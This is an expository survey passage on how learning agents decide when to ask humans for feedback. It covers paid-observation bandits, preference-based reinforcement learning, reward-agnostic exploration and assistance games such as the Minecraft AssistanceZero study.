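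BuFALU's tolerance comes from outside, whereas Tucker and colleagues calculate one from the fee and the horizon. Their Worth-it-Width algorithm also stops when no other option could plausibly beat its choice by more than

w = (8c × ln(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3),

where k is the number of options and δ is the accepted chance that the plausible ranges are wrong. With two options, 10,000 rounds, a fee of 1 and δ = 0.5, w is about 0.21. This settles the problem of ties, because an agent that has to pay for reports can stop without knowing which option is better. The choice of what to check also matters. When Tucker and colleagues let UCB pick the options and waited for the ranges to separate, the agent did about as badly as one that bought every report. UCB seldom returns to an option that looks worse, so that option's range never gets narrow enough.

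### Why judging one report at a time stops too soon

The one-step value of information is what the next report is worth on its own, without counting any reports the agent might buy later. It can be zero for the first question, as in the A-or-B example with unreliable answers, and in a bandit it can also be zero after the agent has started asking. An agent that buys a report only if this value is more than c will then stop asking.

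Suppose the agent has bought ten reports on each of two options, and people liked A six times and B four times. One more favourable report would raise B's average from 0.4 to 0.45. One unfavourable report on A would lower its average from 0.6 to 0.55. A stays ahead either way, so the next report has a one-step value of zero, and the agent stops even if a million rounds remain. The same is true if A leads by 50 to 49 after a hundred reports on each. Yet five favourable reports in a row would bring B level with A in the first example, and with a million rounds to go, finding out whether B is better would be well worth it.

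Krueger and colleagues conclude that the agent has to consider several reports together. It could do this exactly by working backwards through everything it might have seen, but the number of cases grows as T^(2k) for k options and T rounds. With two options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 10^16 cases.

Their substitute is the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates how many reports in a row it would take to bring the second-best option level with the best. If it has tried option i T_i times and that option's estimated average is Δ_i below the leader's, the estimate is

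m = 2 × ((T_i + 1) × Δ_i)²,

using the option for which this is smallest, rounded up and never less than 1. The agent buys the next report only if

c × m < α × (expected regret from choosing the leader now and never asking again),

where α is a setting that the designer chooses.

In the example, m is 2 × (11 × 0.2)² = 9.68, which rounds up to 10. Suppose 10,000 rounds remain, α is 1, and the agent expects to lose 0.02 per round if it settles for A, because it may be wrong about B. The expected regret is then 200. The agent keeps asking if the fee is 2, since ten reports cost 20, but stops asking if the fee is 50, since they cost 500.

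Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic against three other rules, using those two fees and a horizon of 10,000. The knowledge gradient also values several reports together, but it has to approximate the agent's beliefs with bell curves. A second rule asks with probability 1/t in round t, which comes to about ten reports in total. A third stops asking once the underlying bandit algorithm has settled on a single option. Neither the second nor the third rule takes the fee into account, and each sometimes did poorly. The heuristic never quite beat the other rules, but its performance dropped less when the fee changed. In another test, with six options and a fee of 2, it did slightly better than asking for a preset number of rounds, and its results were much less sensitive to α than the preset rule's were to the number of rounds.

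Tucker and colleagues later tested the heuristic against their own algorithms on pairs of options, with fees from 0.01 to 100 and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000. The heuristic stopped checking earlier than their algorithms and chose the wrong option more often. Their Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width algorithms did better at fees of 1 or less, where extra checking is cheap, while the heuristic did better at higher fees.

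The heuristic also did better on very short tasks. With at most 40 rounds, the algorithms with proven guarantees did worse than chance at their usual settings. Fixed-N matched the heuristic only after the researchers raised δ to values such as 50 and 250. δ is supposed to be a probability, so at those values it served only to make the agent less cautious. A guarantee about how regret grows over long horizons is not much help to an agent that will make only 40 choices.

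### Why it costs nothing to ask first

All of these rules have the agent ask for a while and then stop for good. Krueger and colleagues argued informally that an agent that skips a report faces the next round with the same information and less time to use an answer, so if the report wasn't worth buying before, it isn't worth buying now.

Schur and colleagues proved that for any policy, however it mixes asking with acting, there is a two-phase policy with the same expected regret, whatever the options' true rewards are. The two-phase policy buys all its reports first and then plays one option to the end.

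The proof builds the second policy from the first. The new agent simulates the old one from beginning to end. When the simulated agent buys a report, the new agent plays the same option for real, pays for the report, and feeds the result into the simulation. When the simulated agent acts without paying, the new agent adds the option to a list and advances the simulation one round without acting in the real world. It can skip the real action because the simulated agent would have learned nothing from an unpaid round.

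Suppose the old policy would buy three reports in ten rounds, scattered among seven unpaid rounds in which it plays A five times and B twice. The new agent buys the three reports in its first three real rounds. It then draws one entry at random from the list of seven, which gives A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7, and plays that option for the remaining seven rounds. On average it plays A five times and B twice, so its expected loss is the same. It has also paid the same fees. (It would usually do better to drop the random draw and play whichever option the reports favour.)

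The theorem depends on two main assumptions. First, each option's rewards must be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, or the new agent could not move the reports to the beginning without changing the answers. Second, unpaid rounds must reveal nothing, or the new agent could not skip them in the simulation. The proof also counts every round equally, so it doesn't cover an agent that discounts the future and would prefer to pay later. Nor does the argument apply to tasks with many states, where the agent's actions determine what it can ask about next.

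### When some reports cost more than others

A short factual answer takes a minute to check, but a long mathematical derivation may take an expert an afternoon. Schur and colleagues therefore let the fee depend on the option. If a report on one option gives no information about the others, the unavoidable regret in the worst case grows as T^(2/3) times the cube root of the sum of all the fees, so one expensive option among many cheap ones adds only limited regret.

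The agent can save more if similar options earn similar rewards, because a report on a cheap option also gives information about an expensive one that resembles it. The researchers' algorithm C3-GP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each option's reward, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from reports on similar options. The agent finds the option with the highest reward it can be confident of getting. It then scores every other option by how much better that option might plausibly be, and lowers the score if a report on it is expensive or if it might turn out to be much worse. When no score reaches a threshold, the agent stops asking. In one of their theoretical examples, the agent can already predict the rewards of the expensive options almost exactly. It has no need to check them, so the fee for reports on them can rise without limit and barely affect the difficulty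 of the problem.

In simulations, raising the highest fee barely changed the regret of C3-GP but increased the regret of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two older algorithms, which assume that all options have the same fee. Schur and colleagues ran them as if every report cost as much as the most expensive one, so one expensive option was bound to make them buy too few reports. But C3-GP also did better when every report cost 1, and on a problem built from power-plant data with 16 options and random fees between 1 and 5.

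A cruder agent that also allowed for fees did badly. It bought a report every round and picked the option with the highest ratio of plausible reward to fee. Such an agent may keep using a poor option because it is cheap to check. The fee should affect what the agent asks about, but it has no bearing on which option is best once the agent has stopped asking.

### When the agent has to start asking again

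The two-phase theorem fails if the best choice depends on something that changes from round to round, such as which visitor has come to a website. The agent sees this information, called the context, for free before it chooses. An agent that knows what one kind of visitor likes may know little about what another kind likes, so it can be right to skip a report now and buy one later.

Tucker and colleagues handle this with a rule they call Delta Max Regret. The agent keeps an upper bound on how much it could be losing per round, and buys a report if

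(rounds left) × (how much the report would lower that bound) > c.

This rule considers only one report at a time, but it avoids the problem with the one-step value. A report that leaves A ahead of B has no one-step value, but it still narrows the range of what B might be worth and so lowers the bound. Fixed-N follows the same logic, with K/√n as the bound. For K = c = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the 26th report lowers 1/√n by 0.0039, which is worth 3.9 over the whole task. The 64th is worth 0.99, just below the fee of 1, so the agent stops at 63. With contexts, a report on an unfamiliar kind of visitor lowers the bound more than a report on a familiar one.

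In a test on records from Yahoo's front page, the agent chose one of 20 news articles for each visitor over 1,000 rounds, with fees of 0.01 and 0.1 per report. It did as well as a statistical model that had seen all the data in advance and paid nothing. Fixed-N improved over time but bought more reports than it needed. The agent and the statistical model both treated rewards as a linear function of the visitor and the article, so the test doesn't show how either compares with a more flexible model.

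An agent may also have to resume asking if it doesn't know how long it will run. A common solution is to guess a horizon and double it whenever the task outlasts the guess. With K = c = 1, an agent that expects 1,000 rounds stops buying reports after 63. If it reaches round 1,001 and doubles its horizon to 2,000, the formula gives a total of 100 reports, so it buys 37 more. In Tucker and colleagues' experiments, doubling did not worsen the performance of any of the algorithms.

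The hardest case is one in which the rewards can change. Seldin and colleagues studied it in 2014, in the paper that introduced paid observations. According to *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025), the agent in that earlier paper could pay to see the result of any option, including ones it hadn't chosen, and Seldin and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of order T^(2/3). They assumed nothing about how the rewards behave, so an opponent could have picked them in advance to mislead the agent. The agent therefore has to keep asking, because an option that has done badly so far may do well later.

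An agent usually won't know whether its rewards are fixed. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives a single algorithm that handles both cases. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) if the rewards change arbitrarily, and grows only as ln T/Δ² if they are fixed and one option is best. The algorithm buys each report with a probability that falls as the evidence more consistently favors one option. Baudry and colleagues extend this to changing contexts, but their guarantees require the agent to know exactly how often each context occurs.

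These guarantees measure regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, or the best fixed rule when there are contexts. That can be a low standard when people change their minds. Suppose users like only A in the first half of a task and only B in the second. Either option earns T/2, so an agent that always plays A has no regret apart from fees, but an agent that noticed the change at once would earn almost twice as much. Low regret therefore does not show that an agent asks often enough to notice changes in people's preferences.

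## Exploring without labels before asking for comparisons

An agent that chooses among a few treatments can check any of them in any round. In a task with many states, an agent can ask only about behaviour it has produced, so it has to act in the environment before it has anything worth showing to a person. Researchers therefore count episodes, which are complete attempts at the task, separately from labels, which are human judgements. A simulator can run thousands of episodes while a person makes one judgement, so it can make sense to run many episodes that nobody will rate.

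### Why early labels are not enough

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched two clips of 1 to 2 seconds and chose the better one, which they could do more consistently than give each clip a number. A reward model learned to predict these choices, on the assumption that

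probability of preferring clip 1 = 1/(1 + e^(R₂ − R₁)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. If clip 1 leads by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3, they prefer it 95% of the time. An ordinary learning program maximised the predicted reward while people went on comparing new clips.

With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents that saw the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, so people saw only a tiny part of what it did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing cost about $25.

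In another test, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, with labels that the program generated from the true score. The agents did badly. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

A simplified reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model values a clip at

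w × (points scored) − v × (points conceded),

and has to learn w and v from comparisons. A beginner at Pong concedes many points and scores almost none. If no clip contains a scored point, w is multiplied by 0 in every comparison, and no number of labels will reveal it. If w starts at 0, the agent has no reason to try to score, so it may never produce the clips from which it could learn w. A neural network is less predictable than this, because its estimate for unfamiliar behaviour could be anything.

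Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. But varied early behaviour may also help, as Adikari, Peng and colleagues found with simulated robots in *LEMUR* (2026). Their agent first explores for 50,000 to 100,000 steps without labels, earning more reward the further each new state is from those it has visited. All later comparisons use clips from this stage, even though the agent's behaviour keeps changing. With two simulated teachers who wanted somewhat different things, the LEMUR agent came within 10% of an agent trained on the true rewards in a running task, and reached 81% to 97% of that agent's result in a hopping task.

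This suggests that the early clips in Pong failed more because they were too alike than because they were old. The evidence is weak, though, because the tasks differ and Adikari and colleagues gave the same exploration data to every method they compared.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. They called the method a crude approximation and said the value of information would be a better guide, citing Krueger and colleagues.

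*S-EPOA* (2024) gives one reason for the poor results. Suppose each model's estimate of the gap between two clips is the true gap plus a random error of typical size 1. The models split evenly if the true gap is 0, but about 98% of them agree if it is 2. Choosing by disagreement therefore tends to pick pairs that are almost equally good, which people can hardly tell apart. If the models' errors are larger for unfamiliar clips, disagreement can also identify pairs worth learning from, which may be why results vary between tasks.

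According to *PB²*, the models can also start making similar predictions too early, and agents trained on them then behave alike. To counter this, *PB²* trains several agents and keeps their behaviour different, so that people have clearly distinct clips to compare.

The choice of pairs may matter less when the clips are varied. When Adikari and colleagues selected the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, the agent did only slightly better than with random pairs.

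### Exploring first, step by step

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of exploring first into an algorithm with a proof. They call it REGIME. "Reward-agnostic" means that the agent gathers its data without knowing anything about the reward. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The agent explores without labels until it can predict where its actions lead.
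2. It uses these predictions to choose pairs of policies that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not cover.
3. It runs both policies in each pair once and records the two trajectories, meaning everything that happened in each episode.
4. People compare the two trajectories in each pair.
5. The agent fits a reward model to the answers and plans the best policy for it.

For step 2, the agent describes each trajectory by a list of features, such as points scored and points conceded. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. If x is the difference between two policies' average features, the pair's score is

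√(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x),

where the matrix Σ records how much the pairs chosen so far have covered each direction. The agent picks the pair with the highest score and adds xxᵀ to Σ.

Suppose one pair of Pong policies differs by 3 points conceded and another by 2 points scored, and Σ starts with a 1 for each feature. The squared scores are 9 and 4, so the agent picks the first pair. The entry for conceded points rises to 1 + 9 = 10, and the first pair's squared score drops to 9/10. The second pair's score is still 4, so the agent picks it next and has then covered both features.

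The scores don't depend on anyone's answers, so the agent can choose every pair before people start comparing, and many people can work at once. In earlier methods with guarantees, the agent asked, learned and explored again in each round, which kept people waiting.

### Counting episodes and comparisons separately

Zhan and colleagues prove how much data the agent needs to find a policy whose average total reward is within ε of the best. For a task with S states, A actions and d features, the bounds are of order

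pairs of episodes: (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε²

comparisons: κ²d²/ε²

if one ignores constants, logarithms and the length of an episode. The number κ measures how hard it is to work out rewards from comparisons. It equals 2 + e^(2r) + e^(−2r), where r is the largest total reward possible in an episode.

The number of states appears only in the first bound, because the agent can learn how the environment works without anyone's help. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues needs the same order of episodes but requires a comparison for every pair.

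Take a task with 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and r = 1, so that κ is about 9.5. The bound on pairs of episodes is then about 5,500 times the bound on comparisons. Suppose a comparison costs $1 and running a pair of episodes in a simulator costs $0.0001. If an agent that explores first needs one comparison for every 5,500 pairs, it spends $1 on the comparison and $0.55 on the episodes, or $1.55 in total. An agent that asks about every pair spends about $5,500. If a pair of episodes costs as much as a comparison, as it might with a real robot, the totals are about $5,500 and $11,000, so exploring first saves only half.

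These figures show only proportions, because the bounds leave out so much. They also rest on the strong assumptions that people choose between trajectories with exactly the probabilities in the earlier formula and that someone knows in advance which features matter. If every combination of state and action needs its own weight, d in this example rises from 20 to 10,000, and the bound on comparisons rises 250,000-fold. Knowing the right features can therefore save more labels than choosing pairs well.

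### Asking in batches

Step 2 of REGIME is also hard to carry out because nobody knows how to efficiently search all pairs of policies for the one with the highest score. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) replaces the search with random guesses. In each round, the agent draws a set of reward weights at random from those that fit the answers so far and uses an ordinary learning program to find a good policy for them. It then records one trajectory from this policy and one from a comparison policy.

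This is a form of Thompson sampling, which tends to avoid queries that carry a penalty. That does no harm here, because a separate rule decides when to ask.

In the simplest version, RPO, people compare two trajectories in every round. In the improved version, LRPO-OD, the agent stores each pair until det Σ, a measure of how much it would learn from comparisons of the pairs, has grown by a set factor. It then picks the most informative stored pairs one at a time, and stops when it would learn as much from comparisons of the chosen pairs as from comparing every stored pair once. People can compare the chosen pairs in one batch. If the factor is 2, doubling the number of rounds raises the upper limit on the number of batches by at most d.

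Regret over T rounds grows as √(κd³T), apart from logarithms, for both versions. A variant of RPO that only explores finds a policy within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² comparisons. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe this as less dependent on κ than REGIME, but they set it beside REGIME's bound on episodes. REGIME's bound on comparisons is κ²d²/ε², which is smaller whenever κ is less than d. In the example with 20 features, REGIME's bound is about half as large when r is 1, and nearly three times as large when r is 2. (The two proofs define κ slightly differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

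Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on a simulated cart that must balance a pole, with labels generated from the true reward. Over 10 runs, all versions did about as well as a program that saw the true reward. LRPO-OD did best and needed far fewer comparisons than RPO, which made at most 150. The researchers note that in the worst case, any method whose regret grows as √T needs a number of comparisons proportional to T, so the saving depends on the task.

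The program that saw the true reward used about 4.9 million simulated steps in 50 updates. RPO made 900 updates, which would be about 88 million steps at the same rate. The whole run took less than three minutes on a desktop machine, so in this case it was well worth using more simulation to save labels. The test doesn't show whether the method works on harder tasks or with real people.

### How longer episodes affect the two counts

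The episode length H differs from the horizon T because an agent may use what it has learned over many episodes. Longer episodes make both exploring and asking more demanding, though not to the same degree.

For episodes, Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that an agent which must prepare for any possible reward needs a number of order

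S²AH³/ε²,

and that existing algorithms achieve this apart from logarithms. Their result covers tasks in which an action's effects can change from one step to the next. If H doubles and ε stays the same, the agent needs eight times as many episodes. But if each step can earn up to 1, the largest possible total also doubles. An agent that may miss the same percentage of that total can double ε, and then it needs only twice as many episodes. Each one is twice as long, so it takes four times as many steps.

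The bound on comparisons can grow much faster. Zhan and colleagues' bound is proportional to κ²H⁵, where H is the episode length. If the total reward has a fixed limit, as when the agent earns a single reward for finishing, κ stays the same and doubling H multiplies the bound by 32. If the total reward grows with episode length, κ grows exponentially. For example, raising r from 5 to 10 raises κ from about 22,000 to 485 million.

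This happens because people almost always prefer the better trajectory when the gap is large. Under the assumed formula, they choose the worse one about once in 3,000 comparisons if the gap is 8, and once in 22,000 if it is 10. Telling these gaps apart would take thousands of comparisons. An agent may not need to know such gaps precisely, and the bound gives a sufficient number of comparisons, so fewer may be enough.

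As one remedy, Zhan and colleagues propose having people compare two actions in the same situation, judging each by what would follow if the agent acted as well as possible afterwards. A good agent can usually recover from one bad action, so the values of the two actions tend to differ by much less than the total reward. But people then have to foresee the consequences, as trainers had to in TAMER.

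Short clips also keep the gaps small, however long the episode lasts, and they take less time to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and that beyond a certain length, the time they took rose in proportion to the clip's length. The agent learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional relationship held.

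Adikari and colleagues compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps, with 300 comparisons per teacher. The shorter clips helped the agent learn faster at first, but the longest gave the best final results. They kept the number of comparisons fixed, and their simulated teachers needed no time to watch, so the results don't show which length makes the best use of a person's time.

### Exploring places that do not matter

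An agent that prepares for every possible reward will explore many places that no one would send it to. Labels can go to waste in the same way. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that existing methods often have people judge behaviour unlike anything the agent currently does. Their answers may improve the reward model overall, but they do little for the agent's current training. The paper proposes asking people to compare clips of the agent's current behaviour instead. That makes sense if people keep answering as the agent improves, but it cannot reveal the value of something the agent never tries, which was the problem in Pong.

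If the designers can list a limited set of possible rewards in advance, the agent has less to prepare for, and Ridel and Cohen show that the main term in the number of episodes falls by a factor of S (1,000 in the example above). People's early answers can also guide later exploration. *SENIOR* (2025) combines this with a rule for choosing pairs. In six robot tasks, each part alone improved on a standard method, and the two together learned fastest. *UBP2* (2026) prioritises pairs that are both uncertain and likely to contain good behaviour. Methods like these again require people to answer in rounds, and they produce data that suits one goal better than others.

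How much that matters depends on how many goals the agent will have. Zhan and colleagues point out that trajectories gathered without a reward in mind can be used for many different rewards, provided the rewards depend on the same features. An agent that will receive ten goals can therefore use the same exploration for all ten, and a region that is useless for the first goal may matter for a later one. The agent still needs new comparisons for each goal.

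Exploration without labels can also be dangerous outside a simulator, because the agent gets no sign that it is doing harm. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' exploration-only variant eventually found a good policy but performed badly throughout training. Poor performance is harmless with a simulated pole, but Ridel and Cohen list personalised medicine as a possible use of such exploration, where each episode may be a patient's treatment. A simulator removes the danger only while the agent stays inside it, and the simulator's accuracy limits how well the agent can learn there. If no good simulator exists, people have to set limits or offer help before the agent starts to explore.

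## Asking while acting instead of learning the goal first

REGIME, an algorithm that explores before people make any comparisons, separates learning the goal from pursuing it. An agent can instead follow a single plan that includes both questions and work, so it can start the job, ask something halfway through and carry on. Researchers call the formal version of this approach an assistance game.

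The idea predates the term "assistance games". In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier argued in 2002 that choosing what to ask a user is a sequential decision problem. Some parts of a person's preferences affect the decision much more than others, so a program has to weigh the time and effort each question takes against how much the answer would improve the decision. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to work on "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014 and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016.

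### A game with one shared goal

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment. At each step t, the person takes an action a^H and the assistant takes an action a^R. The state s then changes, and both receive the same reward. They try to maximise the expected value of

sum over all steps t of γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; θ),

where θ stands for the goal. It could be a recipe, a blueprint or a set of tests that a program must pass. The person knows θ from the start, while the assistant knows only how likely each possible θ is. The assistant's choices can depend on every state and action so far, but not on θ or on the rewards.

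In this model, the assistant's questions and the person's answers are ordinary actions. The assistant can also learn from anything else the person does, provided it has a human model, which gives the probability of each human action for each goal. When the person acts, the assistant multiplies its probability for each goal θ by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose someone is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie, and she takes some apples out of the fridge. If she would do that 80% of the time when she wanted apple and 10% of the time otherwise, the probability of apple rises from 33% to 80% without the assistant asking a question.

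If the human model is fixed, the person becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the assistant is the only decision maker left. The problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state, in this case θ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this result to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020). The assistant therefore needs no separate rule for when to ask. It compares whole plans and asks a question if the best plan contains one at that point.

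In active reward learning, an agent chooses its questions, fits a reward model to the answers and then acts to maximise the modelled reward. This is a special case of choosing when to ask and when to work, because the agent may only ask in the first phase and only work in the second. An agent without this restriction could still follow any two-phase plan, so its best plan is at least as good. How much better it is depends on the task.

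### A pie with an unknown filling

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* illustrates the difference with a robot that bakes a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere. The robot can make the dough immediately because every pie needs it, but it should wait to make the filling until it can ask the person which one they want.

An example with invented numbers shows when this helps. Suppose making the dough takes 6 steps, and filling and baking take another 4. A pie with the right filling earns 30 points and any other pie earns 15. Each step until the pie is ready subtracts 1 point, and asking a question subtracts 2. A guess is right a third of the time, so a guessed pie earns 20 points on average, and a reliable answer adds 10. The table shows the average total for three plans, depending on how long the person is busy.

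| Person is free after | Wait, ask, then cook | Make dough, then ask | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 steps | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| 6 steps | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| 10 steps | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| 14 steps | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 steps | 2 | 8 | 10 |

An agent that must learn the goal before it starts has to choose between the first plan and the last. It would give up on asking if the person were busy for more than 8 steps. The robot that makes the dough first loses nothing if she is busy for up to 6 steps, and it can tolerate her being busy for 14.

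Once the dough is ready, the robot should wait for her if

w × (u − k) < G − c,

where u is the step at which she is free, k is the number of steps that every pie shares, w is the cost of each step of waiting, G is what the answer adds and c is the query cost. Here G − c is 8, so the robot should wait up to 8 steps after finishing the dough. If only 2 of the 10 steps were the same for every pie, it would give up at step 10 instead of step 14. If each step cost 2, it would wait for 4 steps at most. The robot may not know when she will be free, only that there is some fixed chance of it at each step. In that case it should wait if the chance is above 1 in 8, because the average wait is then less than 8 steps.

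If the robot had seen her take out the apples, it would guess right 80% of the time. The answer would add only 3, so the robot shouldn't wait more than one step for it.

A longer horizon makes it much more important to ask at some point, but only slightly more important to ask today. If the robot will bake for the same person every day for 30 days, her answer is worth 300. But she will be free before tomorrow's pie, so waiting for her today adds only 10, the improvement to today's pie. The question is the same burden whether the robot asks today or tomorrow, so the robot should wait up to 10 steps after finishing the dough instead of 8, then guess and ask her later. Asking today matters much more if the next step commits the robot for the whole month. If it had to order 30 days' fruit this morning, waiting up to 298 steps for the answer would be worthwhile, though ordering one day's fruit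 would be better still if that were possible.

A deadline, by contrast, can be a reason to act without asking. If dinner is at step 15 and a late pie is worthless, the robot must start on the filling by step 11. If the person is still busy then, the robot should guess what they want.

*A sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes both habits as provable consequences of the assistance-game model: the agent does better if it waits to ask each question until the answer matters, and if it chooses plans that keep its options open. But the numbers above show that the robot should ask before the answer matters if the person is about to leave.

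### What the bandit left out

In the bandit with paid reports, an agent lost nothing by making all its queries first, because reports were available from the first round and it learned nothing in rounds without one. In the kitchen, however, the person may be away at the start, and the robot can learn which questions matter as it works.

To see the second effect alone, suppose the person is free at the start. Half the time the fridge contains only one kind of fruit, so her preference makes no difference. A robot that asks straight away always loses 2 and gains 10 half the time, for an average gain of 3. A robot that makes the dough, opens the fridge and asks only if it has a choice gains a net 8 half the time, for an average gain of 4. Asking later is therefore better if the chance that she has left by then is below 25%. If the fridge has only one kind of fruit 10% of the time, that chance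 must be below about 3%.

A robot that plans well would open the fridge first and then ask, which gets it the full 4 with little risk. An agent that has to finish its questions before it acts can't do that.

People may also give better answers later. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training, when people are least sure what information would help the agent. When people explain a goal to each other, they often keep communicating throughout and respond to what the learner does. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) take a step in this direction with a method for robots that are already at work. It shows the person two possible actions and asks which is better, choosing both the question and when to ask it by the expected value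 of the answer.

An agent can learn some of what people want before it asks them anything. In his 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Rohin Shah argues that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn about their preferences from that arrangement. This works especially well for learning what to leave alone, which people are likely to forget to mention. But a robot that relied only on this evidence would conclude that nothing needs to change. Shah therefore uses the evidence to form the robot's initial beliefs, which the robot updates as it interacts with the person.

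### Building houses in Minecraft

Planning for one pie is easy because there are only three possible goals. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20. Laidlaw and colleagues built a test with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, counting air. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

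They first trained assistants with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts behaviour directly from rewards. The PPO assistant could build a house from a known blueprint, but when the blueprint was hidden, it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so the clearest signal from the rewards was to stop placing blocks. The rewards were also noisy because they depended partly on what the person did.

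Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action
- promising actions for the assistant
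- an estimate of the total future reward

A search program then simulates many sequences of actions. In each simulation, it draws the person's actions from the network's predictions and averages the reward over the possible houses. Because each simulation includes the person's reactions, the search can account for what the assistant would learn from them. The assistant plays many games this way, the researchers retrain the network on the results, and the cycle repeats.

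They tested the assistants with two simulated builders on houses that had not appeared in training. The first builder imitates recorded human play, and the second combines imitation with planning.

| Builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
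| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The pretrained assistant works like the autocomplete in a code editor. It predicts the builder's next action and takes that action if it is confident enough. The fine-tuned assistant starts from the same network and then learns to imitate an expert human assistant, as in the first stage of training for many chatbots.

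In one study, each participant built the same house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. On average, they rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

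This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a person's goal can work on a large problem, but it is a weaker comparison with how companies train assistants. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions, and an expert assisted in only half of them, so the fine-tuned assistant had nine sessions to imitate. They did try 540 combinations of training settings to get the best out of it. They did not test AssistanceZero against an assistant trained on human comparisons, because a single move to the left or right is hard to judge in isolation.

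The test also provides little evidence about when to ask, because the assistant can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so it can't ask the player anything. The closest it can come is to place a block it is unsure about and see whether the player removes it. If only the immediate reward counts, placing the block is worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be right, but the player has to correct the mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues expect that language models trained in an assistance game would ask clarifying questions, but they only outline how such training might work.

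### The cost of planning and the model of the person

Exact planning is infeasible for most assistance games because the agent has to plan for every belief it might come to hold, and the number of possible beliefs grows with every possible action and reply. Boutilier had already faced this difficulty, since the standard methods for solving POMDPs could not handle preferences that vary continuously. Learning a reward model first avoids the difficulty because the agent then plans for one goal at a time.

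AssistanceZero partly answers this objection, because it does most of its planning during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search at test time and used the network alone to choose actions, the assistant did just as well, completing 80.2% of the house with the imitation builder. But nobody has shown that its plans are close to the best possible.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, a 2026 paper by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, analyzes a theoretical model in which a person and an assistant interact over T rounds. The person sees the true state of the world in each round, while the assistant sees only what the person does. The paper defines "assistance regret" as how much less the pair earns than it would have with the best joint policies in hindsight, and gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for this setting.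 It also proves that doing better than a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, is hard. If the two share a string of random numbers, regret can fall to about the order of √T. In practice, a person and an assistant would have to agree on such a scheme beforehand, which most users won't do.

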